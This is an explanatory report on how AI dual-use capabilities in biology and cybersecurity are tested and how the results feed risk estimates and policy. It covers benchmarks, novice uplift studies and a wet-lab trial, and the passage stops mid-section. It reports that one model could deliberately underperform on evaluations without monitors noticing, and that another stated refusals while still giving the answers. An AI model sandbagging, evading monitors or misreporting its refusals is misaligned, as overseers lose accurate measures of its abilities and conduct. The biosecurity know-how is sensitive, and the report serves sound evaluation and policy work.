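# Measuring dangerous AI capabilities in biology and cybersecurity, and using the results for forecasts and policy

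## What is measured, and what decision-makers need to know

A dual-use capability is an ability of an AI system that helps legitimate work and could also help someone cause serious harm. Since 2023, AI companies, government institutes and independent researchers have tested AI systems for such capabilities, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Companies use the results to decide which safeguards a new system needs and who may have access to it. Governments use them when they write rules for AI developers or for related industries, such as firms that make DNA to order.

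A test measures what an AI system can do on a set of tasks. A minister deciding whether to regulate needs to know how much harm the system would add, how soon, and how much of that harm a given rule would prevent. Estimating these from test results takes several steps, and each step adds assumptions that the test did not cover.

### What makes a capability dual-use

Biologists worried about dual use long before AI. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives two examples: a system that can identify a harmful biological mechanism can also identify a therapy, and one that improves chemical synthesis may support both medicines and toxic substances. In software, the same search for flaws helps both people who want to repair a program and people who want to break in through it. Safeguards against misuse can therefore hinder legitimate work. According to the *International AI Safety Report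 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, a system that refuses too many questions about cyberattacks is also less useful to the people who defend networks.

Suppose an app teaches people to open locks. Locksmiths train with it, and residents who have lost their keys use it to get back in, but burglars can use it too. Nobody can work out how many of its users will be burglars by measuring how well the app teaches this.

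### Why biology and cybersecurity

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, compares the safety policies of twelve AI developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All but Cohere's cover biological weapons, and all but Naver's cover cyberattacks or malware in some form.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, says a field deserves special treatment when it meets four conditions: AI adds risk beyond what existing tools such as search engines allow, the harm could be severe and widespread, there is a credible path to that harm, and the harm could be immediate or irreversible. The Forum describes severe harm as harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. An engineered outbreak or an attack on several critical systems at once could meet that description. Company policies usually group chemical and nuclear weapons with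 biological ones, but chemical risks have been studied less, and nuclear weapons require material that states guard closely.

The two fields offer very different evidence. Cyberattacks happen every day and leave records and bills, whereas biological attacks are so rare that their history gives little more than an upper bound on how often they occur. The hoped-for benefits are also large, which makes blunt restrictions expensive. The US government's AI Action Plan of 2025, as quoted in CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, foresees "nearly limitless potential in biology" and then warns of new routes to harmful pathogens. (CSIS is a Washington think tank.)

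### Score, uplift, marginal risk and total risk

Suppose a tester gives the lock app a written exam and it gets 95 of 100 questions right. (All the figures for the lock app are invented.) This result is a benchmark score, which counts successes on a fixed set of tasks. It describes only the app, since no person has yet used it to work on a lock.

To test whether the app helps people, the tester gives 200 volunteers a lock each. Half get the app, and the other half use only publicly available books and videos. Within an hour, 60 of the 100 people with the app open the lock, compared with 40 of the 100 without it. The difference, 20 percentage points, is the uplift. It depends on who the volunteers are and what the comparison group may use. If the videos were already good enough, an app that scores 95 could show no uplift.

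Marginal risk is the harm the app adds, here the extra burglary losses a town suffers in a year because the app exists. Total risk is all the town's burglary losses, whatever their cause. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the research centre GovAI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider marginal risk generally easier to measure, because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances.

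Estimates of marginal risk can depend on the choice of baseline, and developers choose different ones. OpenAI's policy compares its models with the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind's with a world without generative AI, and Microsoft's takes into account open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) already in circulation. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews such policies and finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they mean. If five lock apps are already on sale, the maker of a sixth can truthfully report a marginal risk near zero by comparing it with those five. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI, saying that a model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates cheap and accessible capabilities.

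But if each of the six apps is slightly better than the last, burglary can rise a lot from its level before apps, even though every report of "almost nothing" was accurate. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" effect. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) raises the same worry and contrasts AI with older safety practice, which compares the risk before safeguards with the risk that remains after them. A company can use the marginal figure to decide on one release, but a government deciding whether a whole field needs rules also needs the total risk, or at least the change since a fixed date.

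### Expected harm

Both kinds of risk need a unit. *CENTRY* (2026) defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a stated period, and treats it as something that changes with the conditions of deployment rather than a fixed property of a model. For deliberate misuse, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, from the organisation SaferAI, break the quantity into four factors:

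Expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Suppose the town has 50 burglars, each of whom makes four attempts a year, and a successful burglary costs the victim $2,000. To succeed, a burglar has to reach the door unseen (80% of attempts), open the lock (40% of those) and leave with the valuables before the alarm brings someone (25% of those). The success rate is therefore 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 8%, and the town loses 50 × 4 × 0.08 × $2,000 = $32,000 a year.

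Suppose the app raises the success rate of the lock step from 40% to 60%. The overall success rate rises to 12% and the total risk to $48,000, of which $16,000 is the marginal risk. If the app also tempts ten newcomers into burglary, the total risk rises to $57,600 and the marginal risk to $25,600. A trial with volunteers and locks could not have revealed the increase from newcomers. Murray and colleagues separate the number of actors from the number of attempts because AI might both draw in new attackers and let each attacker work faster.

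The app raised the success rate by half, but that figure alone doesn't show how much harm the app adds. In a hamlet with two burglars, the same rise costs only $640 a year. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) therefore recommends stating added risk in absolute terms. It gives the example of a 5% increase in deaths from heart attacks, which is far worse than a 5% increase in deaths from shark attacks.

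An average also doesn't show whether the harm comes from frequent small losses or rare large ones. A guaranteed loss of $50,000 every year and a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of losing $50 million have the same expected harm. Much cybercrime resembles the first and biological catastrophe the second, and a government may have good reasons to treat them differently.

### Why a high score can go with low risk

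If the lock app earned a perfect score and every user could open every lock, the success rate would be 0.8 × 1 × 0.25, or 20%, and no further improvement in the app could raise it. If the town then installed better alarms, so that only 1% of burglars got away with the valuables, the alarms would become the bottleneck and losses would fall to $3,200 a year, a tenth of what they were before anyone had the app.

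In biology, the possible bottlenecks are mostly physical: equipment, regulated materials and the skill to carry out complex procedures. Part of that skill is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through lab work and seldom write down. Experts whom the Federation of American Scientists (2026) consulted said that tacit knowledge and the variability of biological data are among the reasons uplift is hard to quantify. This is why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* can cite a model that outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology protocols and still call the effect on real-world risk substantially uncertain.

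Cyber tests also have gaps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an AI system that placed in the top 3% of a high-school-level hacking competition in 2025 but solved no challenges in a professional one. Systems that can find flaws in source code do not reliably find them in targets whose code they cannot see. Most evaluations also test single skills rather than a whole attack.

A high score can still indicate danger. If the lock had been the bottleneck and only 5% of burglars could open it, an app that raised that share to 25% would have multiplied burglaries by five. A modest gain at the bottleneck matters more than an excellent result at any other step, so an evaluator has to know the steps, and which one is the bottleneck, before interpreting a score.

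### Synthetic DNA

Policymakers have paid particular attention to one physical step in biology, obtaining synthetic DNA. DNA is a long molecule built from four chemical units, and the order of the units carries the instructions for living things. Synthetic DNA is made to order from a written sequence. A customer sends the sequence to a manufacturer as a text file, and the manufacturer sends back the DNA in a tube.

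University laboratories, drug and vaccine developers, makers of diagnostic tests, and firms that engineer enzymes or crops order synthetic DNA. Ordering it is often quicker than extracting and editing DNA from an organism, and some projects need sequences that no organism contains. A typical customer might order the gene for a single human protein to produce the protein in yeast and study it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes synthetic DNA as probably the most straightforward way to create a modified pathogen. A chatbot can give advice, but someone still has to supply the DNA. In DNA synthesis screening, the companies that supply it check orders and customers before filling the orders.

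### From score to decision

A full argument for or against a policy goes from a test score to uplift, then to expected harm, a date, the policy's effect, its costs and benefits, and finally a decision. Each step requires information or judgment that the previous step doesn't provide.

| Link | What one has to assume | In the lock example |
|---|---|---|
| Score to uplift | The test resembles the real task, and people can put the system's answers to use | An app that passes the exam also helps a beginner with a lock in hand |
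| Uplift to expected harm | Trial participants resemble would-be attackers, and the estimates for the other factors hold | Burglars at night do as well as volunteers in a classroom |
| Expected harm to date | Capabilities keep improving at a known pace, and attackers adopt them | The next app arrives on schedule, and burglars download it |
| Date to policy effect | Analysts know what attackers and firms would do with and without the rule | A burglar who cannot buy picks in one shop does not go to the next |
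| Policy effect to costs and benefits | Lives, money and lost research fit on one scale | A prevented burglary and a locked-out resident both have a price |
| Costs and benefits to decision | Somebody with authority has settled how much risk to accept | The town council tolerates some burglary for the sake of working locksmiths |

The harm formula multiplies four factors, so their errors multiply too. If the estimate of each factor were a third of its true value, the true harm would be 81 times the estimate. All four are unlikely to be that far off in the same direction, but a high estimate ten or more times the low one would not be surprising.

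Most company policies go almost directly from score to decision by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability that trigger stronger safeguards. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) object that these thresholds limit what a model can do but leave the risk itself unmeasured, because capabilities are indicators of risk, not measures of it. US aviation rules, by contrast, require that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody has figures of that quality for AI, which is a fair defence of the companies' approach. Researchers have begun to model the risk explicitly, including in GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* and, for cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to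 AI Misuse* (2025).

### The 2024 challenge to claims of AI biorisk

Much of the debate stems from a demand for better evidence. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) argued that anyone who claims an AI model increases biological risk needs a sound threat model, which is an account of who would do what with the AI model and how harm would follow, and a robust test of that account. The paper examined the published evidence and found that it fell short on both.

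They mainly challenged the idea that chatbots raise the risk by giving people information and helping them plan. In an early study, Soice and colleagues had students with no scientific training question chatbots, and concluded that the technology would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible. The study had no comparison group with ordinary internet access, so it couldn't show whether chatbots helped more than the internet alone. Later studies by RAND, with 45 participants, and OpenAI, with 100, included this comparison, and neither found a statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for Claude 3 without full statistical detail.

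Peppin and colleagues also knew of no empirical study that linked better information from a chatbot, an early stage in the threat model's long sequence, to success at the later, physical stages. They similarly argued that specialised AI tools for biological design still needed skilled users, laboratories and scarce data. They concluded that harm from AI in biology was a future risk rather than an immediate threat, but that dismissing it would be irresponsible.

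The argument about method has held up better than the reading of the evidence. A small study that finds no significant uplift does not show that there is none. If 12 of 20 volunteers open a lock with the app and 8 of 20 open it without, chance could easily explain the gap, but so could a real effect of 20 percentage points. The models in those studies are also long out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a newer trial in which AI systems without safeguards gave substantially more help than the internet alone on tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon. It also calls for larger studies to confirm such results.

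Peppin and colleagues recommended that policy aim to build more precise threat models and robust tests, rather than rely on or mandate assessments that lack rigour. Several developers have since added safeguards before the evidence was conclusive. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, its tests had not definitively shown that the model had reached the company's threshold for weapons-related capabilities. The company applied the stronger safeguards anyway, because it could not rule out that further testing would show the model had reached the threshold.

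## Testing biological knowledge and computer-based skills

Most of the evidence on AI and biology comes from benchmarks, partly because they are quick to run. SecureBio, an independent group that tests models for biological risk, had one week in April 2026 with two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That was enough time to ask the model hundreds of questions many times over and give it a dozen computer tasks, but not to recruit volunteers and run a laboratory trial.

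### How a biology benchmark is built

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, some with images, about practical work in virology laboratories, especially why experiments go wrong. It focuses on methods with dual-use potential and leaves out overtly hazardous material. LAB-Bench, released in 2024, covers routine tasks in biology research: finding facts in the literature, reading figures, looking things up in databases, spotting mistakes in lab procedures, and working with DNA sequences. Anthropic used part of LAB-Bench and a virology test that includes images to assess Claude Opus 4.5.

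For *LABBench2*, the successor to LAB-Bench, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) hired biologists who had doctorates or were working towards them. To write a question about a faulty procedure, an expert took a real procedure, changed a detail so that the experiment would clearly fail, described the failed result and asked what had gone wrong. Other experts then reviewed each question over several rounds. A question about a figure had to be impossible to answer from the rest of the paper, and no other source could contradict the answer.

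Questions about DNA sequences took less work. A biologist wrote 20 templates, and the team expanded each into 20 variants. Many of these questions have more than one correct answer, so a program checks each response, in some cases by simulating the experiment. This method only works for tasks that a program or a grader can mark, and Laurent and colleagues acknowledge that they chose abilities that are easy to measure.

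### Multiple-choice, written and agentic tasks

Each question in the Virology Capabilities Test lists between four and ten statements, and the test-taker has to pick out all the true ones (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). Random guessing would succeed about once in 16 attempts with four statements and once in 1,000 with ten, compared with once in four on an ordinary multiple-choice test with four options. A score of 50% is therefore much better than it sounds. However, the test-taker only has to recognise correct statements, which is easier than giving good advice unprompted.

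Open-ended questions don't offer answer choices that could help a model. SecureBio's World-Class Biology test has 96 such questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. Graders check each answer against a list of points it must include and points it must not include. This format is closer to what users ask of a chatbot, but the score also depends on the grader.

Results from the two versions of LAB-Bench show how much question format matters. LABBench2 tests similar skills to the original, but drops the multiple-choice options and often makes the model find the source itself. Accuracy fell by 26% to 46%, depending on the model and the kind of task. Models were good at reading a figure when given the image, worse when given the whole paper, and worse again when they had to find the paper. Many of the questions were also new, so the format may not explain the whole drop.

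An agentic task requires the model to complete a job in several steps with software tools. SecureBio's ABC-Bench has three such tasks: one involves designing DNA fragments that a manufacturer could produce, another tests DNA synthesis screening, and the third requires writing code for a laboratory robot. Agentic tasks can expose failures that a quiz cannot. For example, GPT-5.5 reasoned well about the biology in ABC-Bench but sometimes lost marks for badly indented code. However, three tasks cover far less of biology than 322 quiz questions do.

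### Comparing models with experts

Interpreting a model's score requires a human score for comparison. For several of SecureBio's tests, experts had 15 to 30 minutes to answer each question, which they had not seen before, and could use any resource except AI and colleagues. They averaged 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test.

That is a low score for specialists, but the test conditions partly explain it. An expert who identifies four true statements out of five gets no credit. A virologist with a failed experiment would normally ask a colleague, but the rules forbade this. Experts also often answer only some of the questions. SecureBio reports that GPT-5.5 beat all the experts on World-Class Biology except one, who had answered only two questions. Claims that a model beats "all experts" mean that it beats individual specialists working alone under a time limit.

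Models passed many of these baselines some time ago. *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) compared models with experts on eight benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* combined some of those data with developers' own figures. In early 2023, models were mostly below the expert baselines. About two years later, they were clearly above them and had near-perfect scores on most of the published multiple-choice tests. The Virology Capabilities Test was an exception, with scores still well below the maximum. In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* also reported that AI systems outperformed PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge.

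The 2026 scores are higher still. A pre-release version of GPT-5.5 got 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, more than any expert who took it. In June, OpenAI's next flagship scored about 54% on that test and 68% on World-Class Biology, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when models approach full marks on it. A saturated benchmark cannot show which of two models is better, and it also loses its main use for safety. A low score is reassuring because a model that fails basic questions about laboratory work is unlikely to teach it well, but once every new model beats the experts, the benchmark can no longer provide that reassurance.

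Small differences between published scores also deserve suspicion. SecureBio's June report puts GPT-5.6 Sol about nine points ahead of GPT-5.5 on World-Class Biology, which implies roughly 59% for GPT-5.5, but the pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% in April. GPT-5.5's scores also don't cover models developed from it, such as the one in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), which the company trained further for biology and drug discovery. Readers often lack the details needed to compare results. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that developers' reports were generally weak on example questions and on the exact conditions under which they tested a model.

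### Novices with and without AI

Zhang and colleagues measured uplift in two groups of people who had little or no experience of complex biology experiments.

The first group had ten members, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film or psychology. The researchers labelled them "non-STEM", although two had studied computing. Over two months they worked on 206 questions from six benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, alternating between answering with AI and without it. The second group had 47 members with a background in science or engineering and some programming experience. They did the longer agentic tasks, usually one each, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI. They had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

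The control group could search the web but had to avoid AI, including the AI summaries above Google's search results. The other participants could use several leading mid-2025 models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% after statistical adjustment. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 times greater accuracy (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, and the success rate itself rose about three and a half times. In one programming task, on DNA fragments, the average score rose from 16.7% to 77.8%.

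The long virology task was the only one of the eight benchmarks on which AI made no clear difference. People without AI scored 58.2%, and people with it scored 53.4%. Everyone received the key scientific paper at the start, so no one had to find it. The researchers also accidentally left out a required part of the instructions, so the result is weak evidence about whether AI helps with this task.

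On two of SecureBio's tests, the novices compare with experts and with a newer model as follows:

| Who took the test | Virology Capabilities Test | Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices with web search only | 5.1% | 10.4% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Experts without AI | 22.2% | 31.0% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Novices with mid-2025 models | 27.7% | 41.3% | Zhang and colleagues |
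| GPT-5.5 alone (April 2026) | 52.0% | 64.7% | SecureBio |

The novices answered only a sample of the questions, so the last row is not strictly comparable with theirs.

Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert score. This is the study's most striking claim, but the comparison favours the novices. They had up to 90 minutes per question on these two tests, whereas the experts had 15 to 30. The experts also had no AI. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same time and tools, and it might show that experts gain as much from AI as novices do.

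The models alone usually scored higher than the people using them. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%; on LAB-Bench, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. Most participants tried to verify the models' answers but seldom knew enough biology to judge them. Those who deferred to the model more tended to score higher, so uplift could grow without any new model if people learn to use existing ones better. Outside a benchmark, the same deference would also lead beginners to follow wrong advice.

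The opposite happened on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, where novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model helps on open-ended problems. But this comparison is the least reliable, because a few participants had found questions from the test posted in full online, which led the team to stop collecting data on it early.

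Published questions can also end up in a model's training data, in which case the test measures memory. Keeping questions private prevents this, but then outsiders cannot check their quality. Laurent and colleagues based some of their questions on obscure database entries to make memorised answers less likely, but they also put the whole question set online.

The study has two other limitations. All the results on the six question-and-answer benchmarks come from the same ten people, and some participants had experience in evaluating language models. Ten members of the public might have gained less from using AI. The researchers also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards, and conclude that the safeguards hardly work. But some participants may have had difficulty without mentioning it, and many of the questions concerned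 ordinary laboratory work that a well-designed safeguard should allow.

### AI that designs sequences

Chatbots give advice, while biological design tools produce a sequence for a protein or a piece of DNA, or predict a molecule's shape. These tools learn from large collections of biological data rather than ordinary text. In the harm formula, good advice mainly raises the chance that an attempt succeeds. A design tool might also increase the damage from a successful attempt, if it helped a skilled user make something worse than anything found in nature.

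Such a tool can't answer questions, so a quiz can't assess it. Evaluators instead compare its predictions with laboratory measurements that it did not see in training, or use a second program to score its designs. Both methods are fast, but the second program's score is itself a prediction. The conclusive test is to make the molecule and see whether it works, but for a dangerous design, that would mean creating the hazard the evaluator is worried about.

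Harmless stand-ins avoid this problem. In July 2026 Anthropic included two such tasks in its evaluation of Claude Opus 5. One is to model and design RNA sequences, and the other is to predict how well the shell of AAV, a virus used to deliver gene therapies, packages its contents. A good result on a stand-in may not carry over to something harmful, because these methods work best where biologists have collected a lot of data.

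Such tests now include general models like Claude. In 2024, Peppin and colleagues could argue that design tools were of little use to anyone without expertise, but general models can now operate some of these tools. SecureBio's ABLE benchmark gives an AI agent nine tasks from a protein-design project, from planning and retrieving structures to generating sequences and checking them on a computer. GPT-5.6 Sol matched or beat every other model on each task it did not refuse. SecureBio has expert scores for only three of the nine tasks, so the models can't be compared with trained biologists on the other six.

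In ReproBAIT, another SecureBio test, an agent has to rebuild a published design tool from the paper describing it. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered on average 82% of the original tools' published performance. If agents can do this reliably, withholding a tool's code will offer less protection than it used to, and assessing a design tool on its own will understate what a beginner could do with the tool and an agent together.

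### Refusals and hidden ability

Models often refuse to answer questions about dangerous biology, so their scores depend on how refusals are graded. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, but it outscored GPT-5.5 on the questions it did answer. A model that refuses 90 questions out of 100 and gets eight of the other ten right scores 8% if refusals count as failures and 80% if they are excluded. The 8% figure understates the model's ability, and the 80% figure is based on only ten questions, which may well be the least sensitive ones.

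The best solution is to test a version of the model that has never learned to refuse, which only the developer can provide. OpenAI gave SecureBio such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol. On the ABC-Bench task about DNA synthesis screening, the ordinary version refused, while the unrestricted one achieved the highest score that SecureBio had recorded. It used a known method that the testers considered inconvenient in practice. Testing both versions is useful because it shows what a typical user would get and what would be available if the safeguards failed.

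In several ABLE tasks, GPT-5.5 declined the request and offered a safer alternative, but then included correct answers to the original task. In one task, it stated a refusal in every run and still earned marks. An evaluator who counted only refusals would have greatly overestimated the safeguards.

A model might also do badly on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the monitors noticing. OpenAI found this largely by instructing the model to behave that way. The finding is not evidence that Astra has hidden any biological ability, but it makes a low score less reassuring.

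### From the screen to the laboratory

All the tests described so far take place on a computer, including the robot task in ABC-Bench, which runs in a simulator. Laurent and colleagues note that LABBench2 leaves out hands-on laboratory work, unclear goals, and weeks of trial and error. The Virology Capabilities Test includes questions about tacit knowledge, but choosing the right explanation for a failed experiment is a different skill from working with steady hands or noticing that something looks wrong.

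SecureBio's biologists, who questioned GPT-5.6 Sol at length, thought it gave experts meaningful help on dual-use tasks but still needed a person to make up for its limited judgement. The UK government says its institute's findings are results of controlled tests, not an assessment of real-world risk. Zhang and colleagues, whose novices made large gains on tasks outside the laboratory, call the effect in a physical laboratory an urgent open question. A laboratory trial with models from the same period found a much weaker effect.

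## Laboratory trials of help from AI

In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site brought 153 people with little or no laboratory experience into a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks. All could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading AI models of the time. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 5.2% of participants with AI completed the main set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

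This is the largest public trial of its kind. Many specialists had expected AI to help more, and the result has at least two plausible explanations.

### Why run a trial

People who choose to use AI may be more motivated or more capable to begin with than people who don't, so comparing the two groups isn't enough to measure uplift. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to groups by chance. Talent, motivation and experience then tend to even out, and any difference in results comes from either the AI or luck. Statistical tests estimate how much of the difference luck could explain.

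A trial in a wet lab, where people handle physical biological material, also covers what happens after the model answers. The user has to recognise a bad answer, find the right equipment and carry out the procedure by hand. Much of this depends on tacit knowledge, such as how to keep samples uncontaminated and how to tell whether cells look healthy. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* compares doing well on a benchmark to memorising a driver's manual, which doesn't necessarily predict how well someone drives.

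### How the trial worked

Active Site recruited adults from the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Those who took a test of nonverbal reasoning averaged about 115, compared with a population average of 100. "Novice" here means a capable student who is new to the laboratory, not a typical member of the public.

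Everyone received four hours of training in using AI. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to the group with AI and 76 to the group without it. Both groups could use search engines, scientific papers and YouTube, and could read online forums but not post on them. The group with AI could also use any model from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including OpenAI's o3, which had already beaten most specialists at troubleshooting virology experiments. The models ran without the filters that developers add to block dangerous requests.

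Participants had 39 sessions of four hours each to complete five tasks:

- measuring very small volumes of liquid accurately (a warm-up);
- keeping human cells alive over several generations;
- assembling pieces of DNA;
- producing a harmless virus of a type used in gene therapy;
- measuring the amount of RNA in a sample.

Together, the tasks stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The cell, DNA and virus tasks formed the core. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

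Before the trial began, the researchers publicly registered their main outcome, the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. Without preregistration, researchers could look through a study's many possible outcomes and promote whichever difference was largest. Hong and colleagues later lowered the bar for the virus task to a fifth of its original level, to match what their own staff could achieve, and switched to a statistical test better suited to small numbers. They made both changes before they knew which participants had used AI. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know either, because participants worked under pseudonyms and couriers mixed samples from the two groups.

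### Results

Hong and colleagues report the following success rates. A ratio above 1 favours the group with AI.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Keeping cells alive | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
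| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| **All three core tasks** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **0.79 (0.24 to 2.62)** |

The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes 1, so none of the differences is statistically significant. The cell task came closest to significance, and participants with AI also completed it about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with AI and 63% of those without it succeeded at the cell task, a significant difference. However, that analysis leaves out everyone who dropped out, and it is one of several comparisons that the researchers made without correcting for their number, which raises the chance that at least one looks significant by luck.

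The results for the virus task also depend on those for the cell task. Participants had to succeed with cells before they could attempt the virus, so more people with AI (53) than without it (42) could try. Of these, 14 with AI (26%) and 9 without it (21%) produced the virus, a smaller gap than the table suggests.

### "No effect found" and "no effect"

*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends asking what an AI safety evaluation measured and which claims that supports. In the Active Site trial, nine of 153 people achieved the main outcome, four with AI and five without. The trial found no effect, as did the earlier chatbot studies by RAND and OpenAI, but these results don't rule one out.

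Suppose AI doubled each person's chance of success, from 4% to 8%. In groups of this size, about three people without AI and six people with it would succeed on average. But numbers this small vary a lot by luck, so in nearly one out of five such trials, the group with AI would do no better than the group without it.

The confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. For all three core tasks, AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. In absolute terms, the interval runs from a loss of 9.9 percentage points to a gain of 6.9. A gain of 10 points, a scenario in modelling of bioterrorism risk, lies outside the interval, so the result is evidence against an effect that large, at least for these models, people and tasks.

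Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of people without AI and 40.4% of people with it would complete the core tasks. Their planning figures for the cell task were about right. But only 18% of people without AI assembled the DNA, compared with the 58.5% they had expected, and only 12% produced the virus, compared with the expected 42%.

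Researchers calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

### Combining the tasks

Because the main outcome was so uninformative, Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model. Such a model starts with loose assumptions about which effects are plausible and updates them with the data. Theirs allows for differences in skill between participants and uses the results on each task to refine the estimates for the others.

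In the model, AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by an estimated 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of people could do a task without AI, about 28% could do it with AI, but the figure might be as low as 15% or as high as 52%. The estimated probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%.

This is probably the best single number from the trial, but the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the low success rates. The analysis also partly assumes that AI has similar effects on different tasks. For the three core tasks together, it gives a ratio of 1.32, although the raw ratio was 0.79, because it also uses the better results from other tasks. If AI helps people grow cells but misleads them about DNA, an average across tasks hides both effects.

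Hong and colleagues also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. For 21 of the steps, that number was higher among people with AI than among people without it. These 21 results are not independent evidence, because nobody can reach the fifth step of a task without passing the first four. AI seems to have helped people get started and get further, but it is unknown whether they would have finished with more time.

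### Unskilled hands or bad advice

The trial can be read as evidence that practical skill remains a barrier. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, AI raised novices' scores on the Virology Capabilities Test more than fivefold, but it produced no comparable improvement in the laboratory. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text can only describe. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote in a post for METR (2026) that the result suggests a lower risk from AI in biology than most experts had inferred from benchmarks.

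The trial may instead show how novices fared with models that often gave them wrong answers. Joe Torres, the other senior author, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The DNA task left plenty of room for such errors, because participants had to work out on a computer which pieces of DNA fitted together and how to join them before starting the lab work.

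SecureBio and the think tank RAND later reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that only 29 people with AI began their last attempt with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) completed the task. The original coding counted 56 people with AI as having requested the right DNA, which implied a success rate of 21% and made poor manual skill look like the main problem. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones.

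These figures weaken the case that tacit knowledge was the only barrier, but they don't refute it. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 17 still failed. Those who planned well may also have had better hands-on skills, in which case fewer than 41% of the others would have succeeded even with good advice. The figures cover only the group with AI, so they don't show whether people without it planned any better.

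The results of the cell task also don't fit the simple story about tacit knowledge. Hong and colleagues note that specialists had expected the task to be hard, because biologists traditionally learn sterile technique and how to recognize healthy cells from a mentor. But more than half the people without AI completed it, and AI showed the clearest sign of helping on this task. Novices can evidently learn some tacit knowledge from videos and repeated attempts, and people with good manual skills can still fail because of a planning mistake.

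Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. If these improvements had let all 60 people who requested materials start with a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, a rough calculation suggests that about 25 would have completed the DNA task, twice the actual number. This estimate is optimistic, and many of them would still have failed the virus task.

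### How participants used the models

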